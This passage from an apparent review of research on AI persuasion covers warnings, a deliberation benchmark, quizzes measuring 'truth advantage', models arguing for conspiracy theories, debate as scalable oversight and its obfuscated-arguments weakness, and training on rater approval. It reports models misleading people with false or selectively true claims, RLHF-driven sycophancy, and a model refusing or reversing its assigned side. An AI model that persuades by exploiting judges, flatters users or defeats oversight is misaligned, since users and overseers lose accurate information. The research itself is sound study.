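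The wording of the disclaimer may explain part of the conflict with the writing study, but it can't explain all of it. People who are warned only that a model can make mistakes don't learn that it is taking a side, let alone a side they dislike. But Naaman says his team also told people the AI would be biased.

The more important difference may be that people in a conversation have an opponent to argue with, while someone writing her own essay does not. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and found that people who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. For the essay writer, the program's sentence appears as a possible continuation of her own thought, and she may adopt its reasoning while believing she is only choosing how to phrase her view.

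*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* gives this explanation some support from a different task, in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. In one of its three experiments, a general warning did not stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors later on their own. In the other two, warnings also helped during the task.

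The results may also be compatible. If warnings remove a quarter of a 12-point effect, the writing study would have had to detect a 3-point difference. By the earlier calculation, this takes about 560 people per group with first ratings and about 1,570 without them. The writing study divided some 2,500 people among two experiments, several topics and several kinds of warning, so it could easily have missed the difference. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same warning to people who encounter the same arguments either in a conversation or as writing suggestions.

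A warning that reduces persuasion does not show that the persuader was exploiting anyone. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their model to argue for what most academic economists believe, without fabricating evidence or deceiving. Among people who firmly held a misconception, 34 per cent of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22 per cent of those given the stronger warning. Many of those who resisted were presumably resisting good arguments. The literacy study compared factual with emotional appeals for one of its topics, and found no detectable difference in the effects of its warnings across topics and styles. Useful training would make people resist bad arguments more than good ones. Researchers can test this most directly with quizzes and debates that have known answers.

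### Using deliberation as the standard

For political questions, Hewitt and colleagues use the conclusions people reach through informed deliberation in place of a right answer. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, relies on Deliberative Polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey before and after deliberating in small groups.

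Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting rules, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans online. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 groups of proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, and the rest chatted with a model about travel. Unlike the persuaders in most of the experiments above, these models had no instructions to argue for a side.

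For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after people talked with a model to the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support among deliberators also tended to gain support among people who talked with a model. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the control group, but that group was a third as large, which made an association harder to detect.

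The six models influenced opinion to a similar extent, although people liked some more than others. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, including accuracy and enjoyment, while DeepSeek's model scored well. A pleasant manner therefore did not noticeably increase a model's influence here. Frantzi and colleagues similarly found no link between flattery and opinion change.

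The Deliberative Polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but talking with a model left the gap practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but they did not test this.

A model could also match the deliberators through manipulation. All six models acted as ordinary discussion partners, so the experiment does not show whether the benchmark can identify a manipulative one. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

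Others may reject deliberation as the standard because its outcome depends on the briefing material and experts the organisers choose. Hewitt and colleagues add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and may assume an idea of good influence that other traditions, such as Confucianism, do not share. The results of deliberation also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and other issues where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

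A model might also know something important that the deliberators did not, and lead people to a better-informed view in the opposite direction. The benchmark would count this against the model. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, but somebody would have to decide whether the model or the deliberators had better reasons, which is the kind of political judgment the researchers had hoped to avoid.

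## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Some questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, have answers that can be established without a panel of deliberators. On these questions, researchers can have the same persuader argue for the right answer to some people and for a wrong answer to others, then compare how much each group's beliefs shift. A persuader that relies on good arguments should do better with the right answer, because there are usually more good arguments for it.

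### The same average effect, opposite truth advantages

A persuader's truth advantage is the difference between two persuasive effects:

truth advantage = *T* − *F*

*T* is how far the persuader moves people towards the right answer when it argues for that answer. *F* is how far it moves them towards a wrong answer when it argues for that one. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer a set of questions correctly on their own, and two persuaders change this as follows:

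| | Persuader A | Persuader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after it argues for the right answer | 80% (*T* = 20) | 64% (*T* = 4) |
| Correct after it argues for a wrong answer | 56% (*F* = 4) | 40% (*F* = 20) |
| Average effect, in points | 12 | 12 |
| Truth advantage, in points | 16 | −16 |

The two persuaders would score the same in a study that ignored which answers were right. But if each argues for the right answer half the time, A's listeners end up with 68 per cent correct and B's with 52, a rise and a fall of 8 points, each half the persuader's truth advantage. In general, a persuader that argues for the right answer with probability *p* changes accuracy by *pT* − (1 − *p*)*F*. B therefore raises accuracy only if it argues for the right answer more than five times in six.

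Researchers have to measure *T* and *F* against the answers of people who had no persuader, because simply counting how often people agree with the persuader would be misleading. If most people already know the answer, they will agree with a truthful persuader more often than with a lying one, even if neither influences anybody.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 888 people who took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, forecasts and illusions. About a fifth of them worked alone. The rest chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

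Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they promoted. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input might not be helpful. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude, and questions about finance and conspiracies instead of forecasts.

| Persuader | Correct without a persuader | Correct after arguments for the right answer | Correct after arguments for the wrong answer | Truth advantage, in points |
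|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | −9.2 |

Claude changed more answers than the paid humans did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so its extra persuasiveness did not favour the truth. Its truth advantage of −2.9 could easily be due to chance, because only 180 people took the quiz alone and any error in their average counts twice in the calculation. DeepSeek's −9.2 is harder to attribute to chance. On question types used in both experiments, DeepSeek clearly outperformed the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

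However, Liu and colleagues point out that the quiz left more room for harm than for improvement. When 70 per cent of people answer correctly on their own, a persuader can raise accuracy by at most 30 percentage points but can lower it by up to 70. One way to allow for this is to divide each effect by the largest change possible in that direction. Claude's arguments for right answers produced 41 per cent of the possible improvement, and its arguments for wrong answers produced 22 per cent of the possible damage. The figures were 34 and 23 per cent for DeepSeek, and 26 and 11 per cent for the paid humans.

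By this measure, all three persuaders did better when arguing for the truth. But the measure may overstate that advantage, because many of the people who would have answered correctly knew the answer and were hard to mislead, while many of the others were only guessing. The two measures would agree on a quiz that people answer correctly half the time, and Liu and colleagues recommend using quizzes closer to that level of difficulty.

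### Conviction and its limits

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage over the human persuaders came partly from the conviction it expressed. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14, but length did not explain the difference once the researchers considered other features. Only the use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did. Claude used these words more than people did, and their use was associated with greater success. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer roughly 8 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, and the researchers estimate that these words account for about 1.5 of those points.

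If that is right, conviction is a clear case of exploiting a judge, since a model can attach "absolutely" to either answer. But the estimate comes from comparing chats afterwards, and Liu and colleagues warn that these words may reflect some other feature of Claude's writing. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a confident tone did not explain why models outperformed expert humans. Conviction probably helps a little, but there is little evidence that the effect is large.

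Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where agreement with it fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, agreement fell by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points per question. Agreement with the human persuaders barely changed.

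Quiz takers may have learned that Claude was unreliable. Those who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it later chose Claude's answer 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. With human persuaders, the equivalent drop was less than 1 point. It should have been as large as the drop with Claude if these quiz takers simply knew more and agreed less with everyone.

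This supports Stafford's expectation that people will stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. But the quiz favoured this result, since the persuader argued for a wrong answer about half the time and quiz takers already knew many of the right answers. Someone who asks a model about a subject she doesn't know has fewer chances to notice its mistakes, especially if it is right about everything she can check.

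### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and participants' belief in them fell by about 20 per cent on average. This showed that a model could move people towards the truth, but left open whether the same model could have moved them away from it just as easily.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, that tested whether a model could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had similar room to rise or fall. An automated fact-check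 rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments false and 2 per cent true.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Fall in belief when it argued against, in points | Truth advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
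| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

The models that were free to lie had no consistent truth advantage. The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, and of those in the last three, some favor truth and others favor falsehood. These experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else. Some of each effect could therefore be a demand effect, but any part that was equal in both directions cancels out when the truth advantage is calculated.

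Participants did not seem to notice when the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also said they had learned more from the model that promoted the theories, and considered the two versions of the model about equally unbiased.

Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. When arguing for the theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 88.6 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40.7 per cent of the time, yet Claude raised belief more. This evidence is weak because it comes from only a few models.

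### Refusals and misleading truths

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments more than halved its effect when it argued for conspiracy theories and left its effect when it argued against them roughly unchanged. Part of this difference came from the model's behaviour rather than the participants' judgment. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so, and it often argued against the theory instead. When Costello and colleagues excluded such conversations and their counterparts in the other group, the truth advantage fell from 6.4 points to 3.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1).

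GPT-5.2, tested without an instruction to be accurate, is an extreme case. When told to argue for a theory, it argued against it 62.5 per cent of the time and refused another 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer who wants to prevent harm can count that as a success, but the result reflects the model's tendency to persuade and doesn't show that people can tell a good argument from a bad one.

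GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when it was told to be accurate, although only 5.9 per cent of its claims in their favour were clearly false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Ruth's persuader did the same when it described one town and left out two others. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would have found little wrong with many of these conversations.

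The average effects did not favour the truth, but some other results did. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the researchers told people that the model had misled them and the model corrected its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, a similar follow-up conversation did not undo the effect of arguing against theories.

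We would expect this result from the rebuttal and disclosure tests if the arguments for the theories, but not those against them, had exploited people. But the correction was also an unusually strong hint about what the researchers wanted to hear, and it came immediately, so its effect may be larger than that of a fact-check a week later.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect, and no model raised the share who would post in its favour by more than 8.8 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public. Nobody published these posts, but as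 with the petitions, changes in stated belief poorly predicted what people said they would do.

### Two persuaders before one judge

In a debate, an opponent can correct a false claim during the conversation rather than after it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two equally capable models compete by arguing for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues argued that this would reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

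Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain in a long story knew about a leak. One debater claims that he ordered repairs in the second chapter. Her opponent quotes the passage, which shows that he ordered a new sail. Because a false account has to fit the whole story, the opponent can refute it with a single passage, which the judge can check without reading the rest. A debater who expects this would do better not to make the claim.

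Debate should also weaken some ways of exploiting a judge, such as flattering her, writing at length and sounding certain, because both debaters can use them and their effects tend to cancel out. If she holds a mistaken belief, however, only one side benefits from it, so that advantage remains.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single persuader argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst case of training models on human approval, in which people cannot tell true answers from false ones.

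In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters and consultants had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations, which software checked against the text. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 took their place in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection, with models as the debaters and either people or models as judges.

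| Persuaders and judges | Correct without help | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuaders, human judges (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, human judges (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, model judges (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges who consulted GPT-4 in 2023 did well largely because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so, judges still chose the right answer 87 per cent of the time, well above chance. Human consultants arguing for wrong answers deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was also a weak debater that repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent, which may be why debate gave no benefit with GPT-4.

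Michael and colleagues also examined the verdicts that judges got wrong. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had a strong incentive to supply. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, the kind of exploitation that an opponent does not cancel out.

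### Whether debate helps outside a story

The judges in these experiments lacked information only because they were not allowed to read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and the judge hears no opposing argument.

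A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat. Debate clearly beat it when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but gave little or no advantage on the other tasks. Kenton and colleagues also let consultants choose which answer to defend, as a model would in ordinary use. Judges found the consultants equally convincing whether they had chosen correctly or not. Judges were better at rejecting a wrong choice in debates where a debater chose the answer in the same way.

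Two more recent studies tested people on real-world questions they already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with consultancy it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Mainstream and sceptical judges both improved by about 7 percentage points after debate.

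Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, which makes it possible to calculate a truth advantage. Accuracy rose 22.0 points (from 62 to 84 per cent) when the consultant was right and fell 23.5 points (from 61 to 37 per cent) when it was wrong, so the truth advantage is −1.5 points. GPT-4o was highly persuasive in these consultations, but on balance the judges would have been about as accurate without it.

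*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each participant saw only one debate or one consultancy session. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which was statistically significant, while consultancy changed it from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

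Some of the debate group's improvement could be regression to the mean, because the group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. With roughly 100 people per condition, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but accuracy rose in all three groups. Debate probably helps people with unfamiliar questions, but less than it helps with questions about a hidden story.

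Debate may be more useful for helping judges know when to trust their verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges who read a debate were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least that confident were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for all judgments.

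Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they listened to a single persuader. They would have scored better than they did after consultancy by answering "50 per cent" every time.

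### Rating persuaders by who wins

If developers make debaters more persuasive, judges could become more accurate or easier to fool. To find out, Khan and colleagues needed a measure of persuasiveness that did not depend on knowing the right answer. They used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

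*w* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Equal ratings give each debater a 50 per cent chance. Solving for the difference gives

*E*₁ − *E*₂ = 400 × log₁₀(*w* / (1 − *w*))

A debater who wins 75 per cent of the time therefore has a lead of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. Ratings also allow comparisons between debaters who have never met. If X leads Y by 191 points and Y leads Z by the same amount, X should beat Z 90 per cent of the time. This assumes that persuasiveness is a single skill, so the prediction could fail if Z is good at countering X's style.

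Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings is the debater's truth advantage, in Elo points. When a model debates a copy of itself, neither side is more skilled, so the judge's accuracy directly measures the truth advantage. The model judges' 76 per cent accuracy corresponds to about 200 points, and the human judges' 88 per cent to about 346.

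The researchers then compared 20 debaters of different strengths. They made some of them stronger by having the model write up to 32 versions of an argument and another model pick the most convincing. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger truth advantage, and judges were more accurate when two copies of a strong debater faced each other.

In consultancy, unlike in debate, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues think this is because ordinary models already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selecting the most convincing versions improves their lies more than their honest arguments. In a debate, the opponent improves too and can expose the better lies.

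Other evidence for this pattern is weaker. In the 2023 experiment, replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised accuracy in debate from 78 to 84 per cent and lowered it in consultancy from 80 to 74, but chance could account for either change. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped judges only modestly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four games in which one model oversees another. Of these, debate had the highest success rate for a given Elo gap between the two models, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen model grew stronger.

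These findings are compatible if persuasive debaters help only while the judge can still follow their arguments. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo was both the best debater and the best model judge, so that judge could understand arguments about the story even though it couldn't read the story itself. The judges could also rely on genuine quotations. When the researchers removed these, accuracy fell because debaters could lie more easily. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such evidence a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Their debaters also weren't trained to debate, unlike the models in later studies, which were trained by self-play.

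### Arguments that nobody can check

Irving and colleagues' argument assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest opponent's case. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano challenged this assumption in 2020 with what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater may be able to build an argument so long that it almost certainly contains an error, but neither side can locate the error.

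A dishonest debater might defend a wrong answer with a chain of 100 steps, one of which is false. Her opponent knows the conclusion is wrong because he has reached the right answer in a different way. But each step looks plausible, and if he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. The judge will probably see him challenge a sound step and fail.

The judge can't solve this by siding with the challenger whenever an argument is long. Some correct answers also need 100 steps, and under that rule a dishonest opponent could defeat them by claiming there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater doesn't need to understand her own argument, as long as nobody else can find the flaw in it. An argument like this exploits the judge without flattery or bias, because it would work just as well if the conclusion were true.

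The story experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because an honest debater can usually settle a dispute about a short story by pointing to a passage. Michael and colleagues accept that some questions may lead to arguments too complex for the judge. They hope the judge would then at least stay uncertain rather than confidently choose the wrong answer. However, their judges were overconfident when they felt most sure.

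In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different set of rules, called prover–estimator debate. A prover model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator model assigns each claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to check.

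In the example, the estimator could give each step a probability of 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. This casts doubt on the conclusion without identifying the mistake. If the prover can't locate the mistake either, it will have difficulty showing that any particular step's probability is too low.

But if the right figure for each step is 99.9 per cent, the chance that they are all true is about 90 per cent, and the conclusion is probably correct. A difference of less than 1 percentage point per step, too small to argue about usefully, is enough to reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that an honest debater can win without doing much more work than its opponent only if the conclusion does not depend on such small differences. Many long arguments may fail to meet this condition. The result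 is mathematical and does not show how well human judges would do under these rules.

### Questions without an answer key

Most political and moral questions have no agreed answer to measure a truth advantage against. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on such questions. Part of the disagreement over Ruth's speed limit is factual, and researchers could test whether a persuader does better with true claims about stopping distances than with false ones. But they could not mark an answer right or wrong when the question is how many minutes of extra driving are worth one fewer injury.

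Testing only the factual part would miss much of what matters. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims, so a persuader can do well on every checkable fact and still mislead people about the conclusion. A persuader could also have a large truth advantage on quiz questions but none on questions like Ruth's, where the judge has no quotation to check and no score at the end.

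## Training a model on the judge's approval

The experiments described so far measure how well a finished model persuades, but a developer can also train a model to persuade by rewarding it whenever a judge agrees with it. Beth Barnes explained in 2021 that this is tempting because the developer only has to ask raters whether the model persuaded them. Training a model to explain things correctly costs far more, because people who know the subject have to check the explanations. Barnes warned that models could learn to tell people what they want to hear even if nobody set out to build a persuasive model, because companies would train them on customers' reactions.

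### Choosing the best of 16 replies

How much harm this does depends on what else besides merit raises a judge's score. Suppose a model drafts 16 replies to Ruth and a rater gives each one a score:

score = quality + bias

Quality is how good the reasons in the reply are. Bias is everything else that influences the rater, such as length or a confident tone. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 2 for bias. They are independent, so a reply with good reasons is no more likely to sound confident than one with bad reasons.

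The developer keeps the reply with the highest score. The standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 3.95 points above average. Quality and bias contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances, which are 1 and 4:

gain in quality = 3.95 × 1/5 ≈ 0.8

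gain in bias = 3.95 × 4/5 ≈ 3.2

Four-fifths of the apparent improvement is bias. The rater's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with quality, but anyone who judged the replies by those scores would think they had improved five times as much as they had. Drafting more replies increases the apparent and real gains in the same proportion. Training has a similar effect to selection, because it makes the kinds of reply that score well more common.

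The result changes if quality and bias are correlated. With a correlation of *r*, the gains are

gain in quality = 1.77 × (1 + 2*r*) / √(5 + 4*r*)

gain in bias = 1.77 × (4 + 2*r*) / √(5 + 4*r*)

| Correlation between quality and bias | Gain in quality | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 3.2 |

The correlation might be positive if replies with good reasons also tend to be fluent, or negative if the caveats that make a reply accurate also make it sound unsure. The scores go up in every row, even when the correlation is below −0.5 and the developer would get better replies by picking one at random.

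A developer could pay for better judges. If experts' bias had a standard deviation of only 0.5, choosing the best of 16 replies would raise quality by 1.6, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary rater. To gain 1.6 with the ordinary rater, the developer would have to choose from about 3,000 replies, and the chosen reply would also have 6.3 points of bias. With these numbers, an expert rating would be worth buying even at 100 times the price of an ordinary one. But training needs so many ratings that *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls expert judgement without a time limit too expensive to use at scale. On a question like Ruth's, people would also disagree about who the experts are.

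Most developers train against a reward model built from people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters prefer answers that go along with a mistaken assumption, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training against it can make the language model agree more often. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

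### A reward model for political persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues trained some of the models in *Levers* to persuade, using two methods. In fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the other method, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted how much a person's opinion would change given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This is close to the example above, with the reward model in place of the rater.

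The researchers tried both methods on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. The reward model added an average of 2.3 points to the persuasive effect, while fine-tuning added 0.3, which was not statistically significant. The reward model raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive models and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That may be right, but the small Llama relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose every reply. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would need a different reward model, and the study did not test how well a smaller one would work.

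The method did less for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It made no detectable difference in one experiment and added 0.8 points in another, for a weighted average of 0.6. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for selection to help much. Generating more drafts would not have solved this, because the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87, so the gain depends mostly on how much the drafts vary. The reward model also chose only among replies that followed the same persuasive strategy, and it might achieve more if it could choose between strategies.

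Training with the reward model also lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

The reward model predicted only opinion change, and nothing in the selection protected accuracy, so accuracy could fall even if the model had not learned to prefer falsehoods. Across all conditions in *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims made messages more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims.

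The number of claims does not explain much of the gain either. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. The researchers estimated 0.30 points per claim across persuasive strategies, so the extra claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest could have come from more relevant facts, which would improve the arguments, or from a more flattering tone, which would exploit the judge. Researchers could find out by testing in a quiz whether the same reward model raises or lowers a persuader's truth advantage.

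### Training for simulated audiences

Conversations with tens of thousands of people are expensive, so some researchers have language models play the audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real politicians, and social media posts about news stories. The models were told to stay truthful. For each task, GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies. Each person read two messages, gave their thoughts and chose one of the messages.

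In one version of the training, the models learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In another, they also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the originals on new products, politicians and news stories. They also asked GPT-4o to check every message for harmful content. These are the results for the version that included the audience's thoughts:

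| Task and model | Wins above 50 per cent, in points | Harm | Share of messages before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
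| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 for Llama. Across both training methods, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were the two for Llama's disinformation on social media.

The paper's abstract gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. For example, it reports Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent as a 188.6 per cent increase. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

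Several of the increases are also small enough to be due to chance. In the test of 1,024 products, Llama's misrepresentation rose from about 23 pitches to 27. El and Zou averaged three runs of the automated check, which reduces checking errors but does not show whether another round of training would give the same result. Of the increases in the table, only Qwen's on social media is clearly too large to be due to chance.

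False claims can explain very little of Llama's 5.9-point gain in win rate in sales. Misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so even if every additional misleading pitch won all its contests instead of half of them, this would add less than 0.2 points to the win rate. By the same reasoning, disinformation could account for at most 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. These limits would be too low if GPT-4o missed many false claims, and the researchers checked its labels by hand on only 20 messages for each kind of harm.

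Populist rhetoric could explain more, up to about 1.6 of Qwen's 3.0 points in elections. It is also more plausibly a way of exploiting the judge, since a speechwriter can set "us" against "them" on behalf of almost any candidate. El and Zou acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public feeling, but they count it as a harm when a model adopts it only because it wins approval.

The researchers repeated the experiment with audiences described by age, education and income instead of by biography. The trained models' average gains were larger in sales and elections and similar on social media, but harm increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A model could therefore win over an audience without these harms, although misrepresentation and populism increased on average with both kinds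 of audience. Neither audience could look up a product or a news story, so messages were not penalised for being false. In most of these comparisons, the evidence shows that training did not reward accuracy, but not that false claims won votes or sales.

### Judges left out of training

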